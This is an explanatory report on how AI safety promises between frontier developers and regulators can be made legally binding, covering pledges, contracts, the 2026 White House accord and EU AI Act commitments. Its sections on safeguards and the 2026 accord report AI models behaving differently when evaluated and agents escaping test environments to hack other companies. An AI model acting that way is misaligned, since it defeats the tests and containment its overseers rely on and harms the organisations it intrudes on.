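# Legally binding safety agreements between AI developers and regulators

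## What makes a safety agreement binding?

A binding safety agreement is a set of promises that an AI developer negotiates with a public body and that a court or regulator can enforce. It would cover how the developer tests its models, who else may test them, what the developer must report when something goes wrong, and how soon it must fix the problem. It would also set the consequences of breaking those promises. Governments and companies have signed several documents on these subjects since 2023, but as of 4 December 2026, no complete binding agreement with a frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability) had become public.

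### What developers do, and what can go wrong

A frontier developer first trains a model on a very large amount of text and other data. Training produces a file of numbers called the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. The developer then refines the model for particular tasks and teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. Developers call this stage post-training, and improvements in capability increasingly come from it, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Before release, the developer tests the model and sometimes lets outsiders test it too. After release, the developer watches for misuse and usually keeps changing the model and the software around it.

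An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards hold. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, shows how much a practical evaluation can differ from the ideal one. To find out whether a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, a developer would ideally give novices a laboratory and the model, then compare them with novices who had only textbooks and a search engine. Nobody can run that experiment, since it would involve making the weapon. Researchers can substitute a harmless organism, but such studies are slow and expensive, so most evaluations at the time were much simpler, such as a set of biology questions easier than the real task. A model that does badly on easy questions would probably make a poor adviser, but a good score is much weaker evidence that a model could guide a novice.

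Test results also depend on how hard the evaluator tries. A model may fail with one prompt and succeed with a better one, or with extra training or more tools. It may also score well only because it memorised similar questions. So a developer can truthfully claim to have tested a model and still have learned very little about it, which makes it difficult to turn "testing" into a legal duty.

A safeguard is a measure that prevents or limits harmful use or behaviour of a model. Examples include refusal training, automatic monitoring of users' requests, and attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, developers increasingly layer safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage. Developers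 test these layers with red teams, groups of people who try to break them.

Safeguards fail in several ways. Users find patterns of dialogue (jailbreaks) that get a model to ignore its refusal training. A thief who copies the weights can undo that training altogether. Some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that act on computer systems by themselves) escaped closed test environments and hacked into other companies. The developers discovered nearly all such cases after the fact. Some harm can therefore occur before a model has any customers.

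### Five kinds of promise

Voluntary arrangements work on developers that already intend to cooperate, but a commentary in Just Security notes that they cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". Five instruments do this to varying degrees.

| Instrument | Who agrees | Who enforces | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | The developer, alone or alongside others | Nobody, as a pledge | Bad publicity; perhaps a consumer-protection case |
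| Contract with an agency | The developer and the agency | A court, if the agency sues | Damages, or a sum that the contract fixes |
| Undertaking | The developer offers, a regulator accepts | The regulator, often through a court | Whatever the statute provides, such as a fine |
| Settlement order | The developer and an agency, to end a dispute; a court or agency then orders the terms | The court or agency behind the order | Penalties for disobeying an order |
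| Licence condition | The regulator sets it; the developer accepts it to get the licence | The regulator | A fine, or suspension or loss of the licence |

The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is a pledge, with no penalties and no supervising agency, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains. A pledge can still have some legal effect. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* relays the argument that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, could punish a company that breaks a public promise. But the commission would be enforcing consumer law, so it would have to show that breaking the promise violated that law.

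An undertaking is stronger because a statute provides the sanction for breaking it once the regulator accepts the company's offer. A settlement is ordinarily just a contract, but it gains similar strength when a court or agency turns it into an order. Licence conditions give a regulator the most power, since the company cannot lawfully carry on the business without the licence. Sanger gives the examples of drug companies, which do not approve their own drugs, and Boeing, which does not certify its own planes. A licence condition is also the least like an agreement, because the regulator can impose it whether or not the company agrees.

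A document called an agreement may still be voluntary. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported that in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, signed memorandums of understanding giving the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Yet NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no consequence for a developer that stops cooperating.

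### Why a signed document may have no force

*NMWM04040*, a manual page for UK officials who deal with minimum-wage cases, lists the ingredients of a contract. One side makes an offer and the other accepts it, both intend the result to be legally enforceable, and each gives or promises something of value, which lawyers call consideration. The promise of a gift is therefore not a contract in English law, though it can bind in Scots law.

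A safety agreement may not be binding if it lacks consideration, meaning something given or promised in return for a promise. If a developer promises an agency free access to its models and gets nothing back, the promise is close to a gift. The agency can fix this by promising something in return, such as feedback on the model's weaknesses or testing in classified facilities.

Intention is easier to see, because the parties often state it. In July 2025 OpenAI and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (DSIT, 2025), which its last paragraph describes as "voluntary, not legally binding". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the technology minister Peter Kyle signed it, according to MLex's *OpenAI, UK sign strategic partnership for AI infrastructure, security, justice*, but their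 rank does not make it binding. Even without the disclaimer, a court would find little to enforce. The passage on security risks commits both sides to "collaborate" and adds that this "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information, so OpenAI could share nothing under that programme without breaking any term.

In the United States, the official who makes the agreement must also have actual authority to make it. *Margaret Abare v. The United States* (Holte, 2026) concerned a postal worker who had brought a disability discrimination claim. A Postal Service lawyer offered her $180,000 by email, and her own lawyer wrote back that she accepted, but the Postal Service lawyer had authority to settle for no more than $5,000. The judge ruled for the government, even though the Postal Service did not publish its lawyers' limits and an earlier order had told both sides to send someone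 with power to settle. A private party that contracts with the government carries the risk that the official has exceeded his authority.

An agreement may also not be binding if the parties skip the agency's own procedure. In *Kidston v. United States* (2026), a trucking broker claimed in the US Court of Federal Claims that an official of the federal disaster agency had ordered trucks from him by telephone at $1,900 a day. The agency's rules required a written award by email and a shipping document. The court held that if the parties do not complete the steps an agency requires, neither intends to be bound, and it dismissed the $250,000 claim.

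In both cases a private party was trying to enforce the government's promises, whereas under a safety agreement the government would mostly be enforcing the developer's. The lesson probably still applies, because a developer would want the agency's promises in return to be binding, and a developer that wanted to leave the agreement could argue that no contract was ever formed.

### Four tests

Four questions separate a promise with force from one without:

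1. Can a public body enforce the promise?
2. Is the sanction stated in advance?
3. Is the developer unable to change the terms alone?
4. Can a neutral body settle disputes?

A pledge normally fails all four tests. An ordinary contract passes the enforcement test but may fail the sanction test. To win a contract case in the Court of Federal Claims, the party suing must show both a breach and damage from it, and an agency may be unable to prove that it lost any money when a developer skipped an evaluation. Unless the parties agree beforehand on a sum to be paid for a breach, a developer could break a valid contract at little cost.

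The question about changing terms concerns safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out which capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Some frameworks are detailed, but the company that wrote one can rewrite it, and may do so when it becomes expensive to follow. A developer that settles disputes about its own compliance has promised very little, but developers have good reason not to sign an agreement that makes the agency both accuser and judge.

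US law sets a comparable standard for the deals that CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investment, makes with companies to reduce security risks. The deals must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, according to a former CFIUS official writing in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The four tests here cover only enforceability, so an AI safety agreement could pass all of them and still require a developer to run useless evaluations.

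### Rewriting one promise

A hypothetical AI developer might promise, "We will test before release." This promise names no public body and no penalty for breaking it. The developer can withdraw it at will, and nobody has the power to decide whether the developer kept it. It is also so vague that hardly anything would break it, since asking the model one question an hour before launch would count as a test.

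More precision also has drawbacks. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules with broad principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". Regulators can check rules more easily and enforce them more cheaply, but rules go out of date, miss cases and encourage box-ticking. For frontier AI, where regulators still know too little to write good rules, the paper recommends starting mostly with principles under close oversight. The rewrite below tries to follow this advice. It specifies exactly who must do what and by when, which should go out of date slowly, and leaves the content of the evaluations to a schedule that the parties can update. The numbers are only illustrations.

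> **Clause 1.** The Developer shall run every evaluation in Schedule A on each new model and deliver the full results to the Agency at least 30 days before release. "Release" means the first use of the model outside a closed test environment, whether by customers or the Developer's staff.

The choice of verb follows the former CFIUS official's point that a government lawyer would replace "believe" and "should" with "will" or "shall", because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment that uses the first two. The definition of release covers use inside the company, which a promise about public launches would miss. Schedule A would have to specify how much effort evaluators put into drawing out the model's abilities and which tools they use. Though well drafted, these terms are still only a pledge and fail every test for a binding agreement.

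> **Clause 2.** The Developer makes this promise to the Agency as a legally binding contract. In return the Agency shall protect trade secrets in the results and shall send the Developer its comments within 20 days. If the Developer breaks clause 1, the Agency may ask the court to order compliance, including withdrawal of the model.

A public body can now enforce the promise, and the Agency's duties serve as consideration. After *Abare* and *Kidston*, a careful developer would also ask for the document authorizing the Agency's signatory to sign, and for confirmation that the Agency has followed its own procedure. In an undertaking, the parties would cite the relevant statute instead of relying on contract law.

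> **Clause 3.** For each day of release in breach of clause 1, the Developer shall pay the Agency the sum stated in Schedule B.

A fixed payment for breach meets the requirement for a stated sanction and spares the regulator from proving a loss. English and US courts may refuse to enforce a contractual payment that they consider out of proportion to the interest it protects, but a statute can remove this limit.

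> **Clause 4.** Except as clause 5 allows, neither party may change this agreement or its schedules without the other's written consent. Changes to the Developer's own safety framework do not affect its duties under this agreement.

The Developer can no longer change the terms alone. But giving each side a veto brings back the ageing problem that Schuett and colleagues describe, since a developer could refuse to replace an evaluation that its models had long outgrown. The last clause covers both this problem and ordinary disputes.

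> **Clause 5.** Either party may refer a dispute, or a refusal to update Schedule A, to a panel of three technical experts. Each party shall appoint one expert, and those two shall appoint the third. The panel shall decide within 14 days, and the Developer shall not release the model before the panel decides. Either party may appeal to the court on a point of law.

A panel that neither side controls lets the promise pass the fourth test. The ban on release keeps the Developer from launching first and arguing afterwards. The 14-day limit keeps the Agency from blocking a launch indefinitely with one objection after another, as long as the panel hears all objections to a given model together.

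## How well have developers kept voluntary pledges?

A binding agreement is expensive because the agency has to pay lawyers and technical staff, and the developer may lose weeks of sales while a panel settles a dispute. The expense is justified only if developers fall short of their voluntary pledges. Few people have tried to measure whether they do, but two studies help. One compares companies' published conduct with the promises they made to the White House in 2023. The other examines what happened to the promises when developers revised them.

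### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so companies could sign it without making commitments about their existing products. The September version applied to models more powerful than each company's own best model.

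Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies complied. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check from outside. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a phrase taken word for word from the commitments, and applied them to all 16 companies. A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the phrase described. Two of the researchers scored all 480 combinations separately and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording. For example, one commitment included "empowering trust and safety teams", and the researchers had to decide what would count as empowering a team.

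The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The Forum members' average matters more here because an agency would want a safety agreement with OpenAI or Google but has little reason to seek one with Adobe or Salesforce.

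| Commitment | Average, 16 companies | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team models, inside and outside the company | 35% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | 53% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Protect model weights | 17% | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
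| Publish capabilities, limits and test results | 64% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| Research risks to society | 55% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0% | 67% | 67% |

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17%, and eleven scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%. The whole difference seems to come from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which has 0% in the text and 100% in the charts. Both averages are poor, and theft of the weights is one of the more serious risks.

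A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would have scored zero. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything. The researchers accept that companies may have good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights. They also point out that at least one company had documented each of the security measures, so most of the others could probably have disclosed more.

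The scores can also overstate compliance. Companies earned points for describing an action, and no outsider checked whether they had taken it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The 92% score for marking AI-generated content includes companies that had nothing to mark because they make no audio or image models. The eight that do make them averaged 83.9%. Real compliance could therefore be higher or lower than 53%. That figure is also nearly two years old, and most of the models that now worry regulators did not exist when the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

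The study also can't show that the pledges changed anyone's behaviour. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and both received credit for this because of their 2024 memorandums with the US AI Safety Institute. This suggests that a binding agreement would add little to duties that also serve as marketing, but might add a lot to security for model weights and government access, which cost money and win few customers.

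A year after the first signing, *MIT Technology Review* had asked the original seven companies what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the investigation found progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on sharing information or rewarding outside reports of flaws. The two exercises used different evidence, one documents and the other replies to a journalist, so their broad agreement makes the overall pattern more believable.

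### Promises that change after publication

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed a second set of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which cover risk management, accountability and openness to outsiders. The group overlapped with the White House list but was more international, with new signatories including Mistral AI, Samsung, Naver and Zhipu.ai. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that published a safety framework after the summit. If that count is complete, at least four of the 16 signatories did not.

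A developer can comply perfectly with its current framework because it has deleted the promises it was about to break, and a scorecard like the one for 2023 would miss this. Zhu studied whether outsiders could notice such deletions. The study compared twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from the seven developers that had published at least two labelled versions, and followed 710 commitments from the earlier text to the later one. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the duty was, what the developer had to disclose, or what followed from a bad result.

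Zhu then checked each change against the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. A change counted as announced if someone who read only that account would learn that the specific commitment had changed, and in which direction. It counted as partially announced if the account mentioned only the general type of commitment, without the direction or substance of the change, and as silent otherwise. In one revision, Google DeepMind dropped the figures from a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old text gave the example of acceleration to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, and the new text referred only to "historical rates". The announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

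Eight of the twelve revisions came with the developer's account of what had changed. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which developers fully announced 36%, partially announced 34%, and did not announce 30%. Zhu's headline figure of 64% combines the last two groups. It is a fair measure of how much a reader who relied on these accounts would miss, but "undisclosed" is too strong a word for changes that the developer had mentioned in general terms. All of the text was public, so a patient reader could have found every change by comparing the two versions.

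The 64% excludes the other four revisions, which were by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI published no account of any of them, and counting their 88 changes as unannounced would raise the figure to about 71%. Zhu also left out five revisions for which Anthropic had published a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Including these would lower the figure, but probably not by much, since the one that Zhu traced had only five material changes.

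The coding is less reliable than the precise percentages suggest. Claude did the first pass, although its developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies under study. Zhu then reviewed a large share of the results, including every row on which later runs of the model disagreed, but no second person coded anything independently. As a check, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two models scored at least 0.92 on whether a change was material and what kind of change it was, but only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced it, which is below the 0.667 that researchers usually want even for tentative conclusions.

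Almost all of that disagreement was over whether a change was announced or only partially announced. The coders agreed 94% of the time on whether a change was silent or mentioned at all. The 30% figure is therefore probably more reliable than the 64% figure, though Zhu's rechecks had earlier moved 84 changes from silent to partially announced. A cautious reading is that developers did not mention roughly three changes in ten, and described a further third too vaguely for a reader to find them.

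Excluding entirely new commitments, 75% of the material changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers did not fully announce 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. OpenAI's commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" became a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since the staff who write changelogs may simply be keener on the parts they have added. Developers also added 173 new commitments across the twelve revisions, a third of them in a single revision by Meta.

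### An announced change: Anthropic's pause pledge

Better announcements would not solve the whole problem, because a developer can weaken a pledge openly, as Anthropic did in February 2026. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Zhu found that Anthropic's announcement explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments.

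The reason was competition, which is a partly valid concern. If one developer stops while close rivals continue, it loses customers and influence, and the public may be no safer because the rivals release similar models anyway. But rivals were always going to be close at some point, and a pledge to pause is most valuable when the developer has the most to lose by pausing. Competition is also a reason to bind several developers at once, since each could then pause without losing market share to the others.

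Zhu counted 86 material changes in this well-publicised revision. Anthropic fully announced 28 of them, partially announced 31 and did not announce the other 27. One of the unannounced changes removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than the baseline. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, a better record than any other developer in the study, but not for this one, which was its largest.

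### The White House accord of September 2026

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its models escaping test environments and entering other organisations' systems, and that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed escapes. On 29 September President Trump and six executives responded by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is now Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence). The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies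 had joined the 2023 commitments.

The accord is very short. In the passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, it opens with "we believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", a statement of belief that a company cannot breach. It then lists four "layers of controls and audits", includes a promise to meet and agree on standards, and adds that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. It ends more firmly, stating that the companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not any law requires it.

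The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed some, which CNA, the Singapore news channel, reported from a White House statement. (The statement lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, where the September list had xAI.)

| Layer in the accord | Date agreed in December | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | How strict the minimum must be |
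| An internal team that checks the controls and sees that problems are fixed | Team in place by 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a release |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, and when the first audit is due |
| An independent committee of the board | Companies "will aim to" hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | What happens if the committee finds a breach |

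In the first layer, the companies agreed to monitor their models around "critical areas", but nobody has yet fully defined these areas, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

Like most pledges, the accord fails all four tests for a binding promise. The task force can only ask the companies about their progress. Trump mentioned a possible ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but did not say who would sit on it or what it could do. The text specifies no sanctions. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency with the best chance of punishing a broken public promise.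 Any signatory can withdraw or reinterpret its duties, since the companies write the standards themselves. No neutral body can settle a dispute. The external auditor comes closest, but the company hires it to assess the company's controls, not to rule on whether the company has kept its commitments.

The December dates do not change these answers. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as still "nonbinding" after the meeting, and a company that misses a date will face a question from the White House at most. But the dates make failure easier to see. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show completion. A pledge to "hire an external auditor by 31 December" comes much closer to meeting that recommendation than the pledge about "empowering trust and safety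 teams" did.

Supporters of the accord make other good points. Developers currently do most of their own safety testing, so any outside assessor is an improvement, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes. A board committee would bring safety problems to directors who might otherwise never hear of them. Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step and told reporters that it was a start and, in effect, "not the only thing we will ever do". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers it "in many ways a positive step", though one that leaves questions unanswered. Voluntary schemes also let companies try different methods before a regulator settles on one, which is useful while nobody knows how best to audit a frontier developer.

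Perhaps the best argument for the accord is that the realistic alternative in September 2026 may have been no federal action at all, even though a binding agreement would have been better in principle. Trump opposes federal legislation, Congress is at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that technological change made Congress's earlier ideas for AI law obsolete. The companies also agreed to have auditors in place about three months after signing, which is faster than most legislatures could manage.

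Critics doubt that self-policing can work while developers are racing each other. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race will reduce the risks. Some recent evidence supports them. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Internal teams like those in the accord's second layer can raise concerns, but they depend on executives to act on them.

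The accord also has the same main flaw as the 2023 commitments, which Wang and colleagues criticised for including no way to monitor companies' conduct or report it to the public. None of the accord's four points requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, or even the auditor's name. The auditor and the internal team report to a committee of the company's board. If a signatory hires a weak auditor on 31 December, or hires nobody, outsiders may learn of it only if the company or the White House chooses to tell them.

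## Which laws can turn a developer's promise into an obligation?

The White House accord fails the four tests because no statute backs it. Several statutes already let public bodies enforce a company's promises, though legislators wrote most of them for other kinds of business. The table compares five of these laws with an ordinary contract. It omits export controls, which led to Anthropic's settlement with the US Commerce Department in June 2026.

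| Route | Who can use it | What a breach leads to | Known use on a frontier developer's safety promises by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | New or reopened proceedings, but apparently no fine for the breach itself | None; only information requests so far |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 71 | European Commission, for very large platforms and search engines | A fine for the breach itself | None; ChatGPT's duties start in January 2027 |
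| California's SB 53 | State Attorney General | A civil penalty | In force, but no known penalty |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | An order, then penalties for disobeying it | An open inquiry, but no known order |
| Contract with a US agency | Any agency with authority to make it | Damages, or a sum that the contract fixes | Voluntary testing agreements only |
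| Australian enforceable undertaking | A regulator whose statute allows it | Court orders, including repayment of gains | None |

### Commitments under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. Only the European Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line, according to the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu.

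*Article 93*, as published on the European Commission's website, allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with certain duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model then offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission may make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The developer writes the first draft of this undertaking, and the prospect of a recall gives it a reason to offer good commitments.

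Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that commitments under the AI Act closely resemble those in EU competition law, where companies offer to change their behaviour to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law. In the *Alrosa* case of 2010, the EU Court of Justice accepted that such commitments may go beyond what the Commission could have imposed. If judges took the same view of the AI Act, a developer could make binding commitments even where the Commission's own powers are doubtful, such as over models still in testing.

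The weak point is what happens after a breach. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does one of four things:

1. It infringes the relevant provisions of the Act.
2. It ignores a request for information or documents, or gives false or misleading answers.
3. It fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93.
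4. It refuses the access needed for an evaluation.

Breach of a binding commitment is not on the list. Commitments appear only in the rule on the size of a fine, which requires the Commission to take them into account.

The Commission could argue that a broken commitment falls under the first or third ground. But the paragraph on commitments gives the Commission a power without expressly placing a duty on the provider, and a commitment is something the provider offered, not a measure the Commission requested. Courts also tend to read penalty provisions narrowly. Until the Court of Justice rules, it is safer to assume that the Commission cannot fine a provider for the breach alone.

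The Commission's procedural rules only partly fill this gap. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), the Commission may reopen closed proceedings if binding commitments "are not respected". But an implementing regulation cannot add to the Act's four grounds for fines, so the Commission would still have to prove one of them.

Suppose a developer commits to keep its agents off the open internet until it has repaired its test environment, then breaks that commitment. The Commission would have to open or reopen proceedings, send its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply, and show that the developer had failed in its underlying duty to reduce risk. It might instead formally request the same precaution and fine the developer if it ignored the request. But it can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation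 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission would therefore do well to complete an evaluation before it accepts any commitments, so that it can make the request as soon as the developer breaks them.

The regulation leaves a developer little to gain by dragging out talks with the Commission. In urgent cases, if the Commission has preliminary evidence of an infringement, it can order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It normally has five years to impose a fine, and inviting the developer to a structured dialogue restarts that period, up to a general limit of ten years.

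### The stronger rule in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, has a similar procedure with a clearer sanction. Its text, reproduced in the compliance firm Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, lets a very large platform or search engine offer commitments during proceedings and lets the Commission make them binding. It also lists failure to comply with a binding commitment as a separate ground for a fine. EU competition law has the same rule, but the AI Act does not.

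For example, in June 2025 the European Commission accepted commitments from the shopping platform AliExpress under the Digital Services Act (DSA), covering matters such as hidden links to counterfeit goods, checks on sellers and researchers' access to data. Any breach of these commitments "would immediately result in a breach of the DSA" (European Commission, *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding*, 2025). The commitments last five years. A dedicated team at AliExpress monitors them and reports to an independent trustee, who gives the Commission an opinion at set dates and whenever something looks wrong.

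Much of this would suit a safety agreement. A trustee would be especially useful to the AI Office, which is short of staff. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. As an outside monitor, the trustee could read the developer's logs and test reports all year, leaving the office to deal with any problems.

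On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated OpenAI's main product, ChatGPT, a very large online search engine under the DSA, because it searches the web to answer questions and OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly EU users of that function. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*. If the Commission opened proceedings, OpenAI could offer commitments, and the Commission could fine it for breaking them. But the commitments would have to concern DSA duties, such as limiting illegal content and harm to minors. The DSA is a good model for a safety agreement, but it probably could not make one binding, because an agent escaping from a laboratory before release has little to do with a search engine.

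### How far the Commission has gone

The Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August and describes two groups of requests, one on safety, outside evaluation and monitoring, and the other on training data and copyright.

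The European Commission then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents in October and again on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the Commission always begins by requesting information and that investigations are possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

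According to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, by early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps before the end of the month. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. No commitment under Article 93 had become public.

These two cases could well produce the first binding commitments, because both sides have something to lose in court. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing, but does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If the Commission lost on this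 point, it would lose much of its power over the incidents that worry it most. The companies risk a fine and a public finding against them. Binding commitments on how the companies run tests would let both sides avoid a ruling, but might leave the law unclear for everyone else.

### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The AI Act's duties are broad, so the European Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the Commission, calls the code a "voluntary tool" and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. Meta did not sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one relevant to frontier risks.

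Signing the code mainly changes how a developer proves that it obeys the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories may rely on the code to show compliance, and the Commission will focus on whether they follow it. A developer that doesn't sign must show compliance another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information and model access. Signing may also reduce a fine, since the Commission must consider promises made in the code when it sets the amount.

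The code itself remains a pledge. A signatory can withdraw at any time, and an update applies only to companies that sign it again. Departing from the code is not one of the four grounds for a fine, but it may be good evidence that the company has infringed the Act. A developer that withdraws still has all its duties under the Act and loses only the easier way to prove that it meets them.

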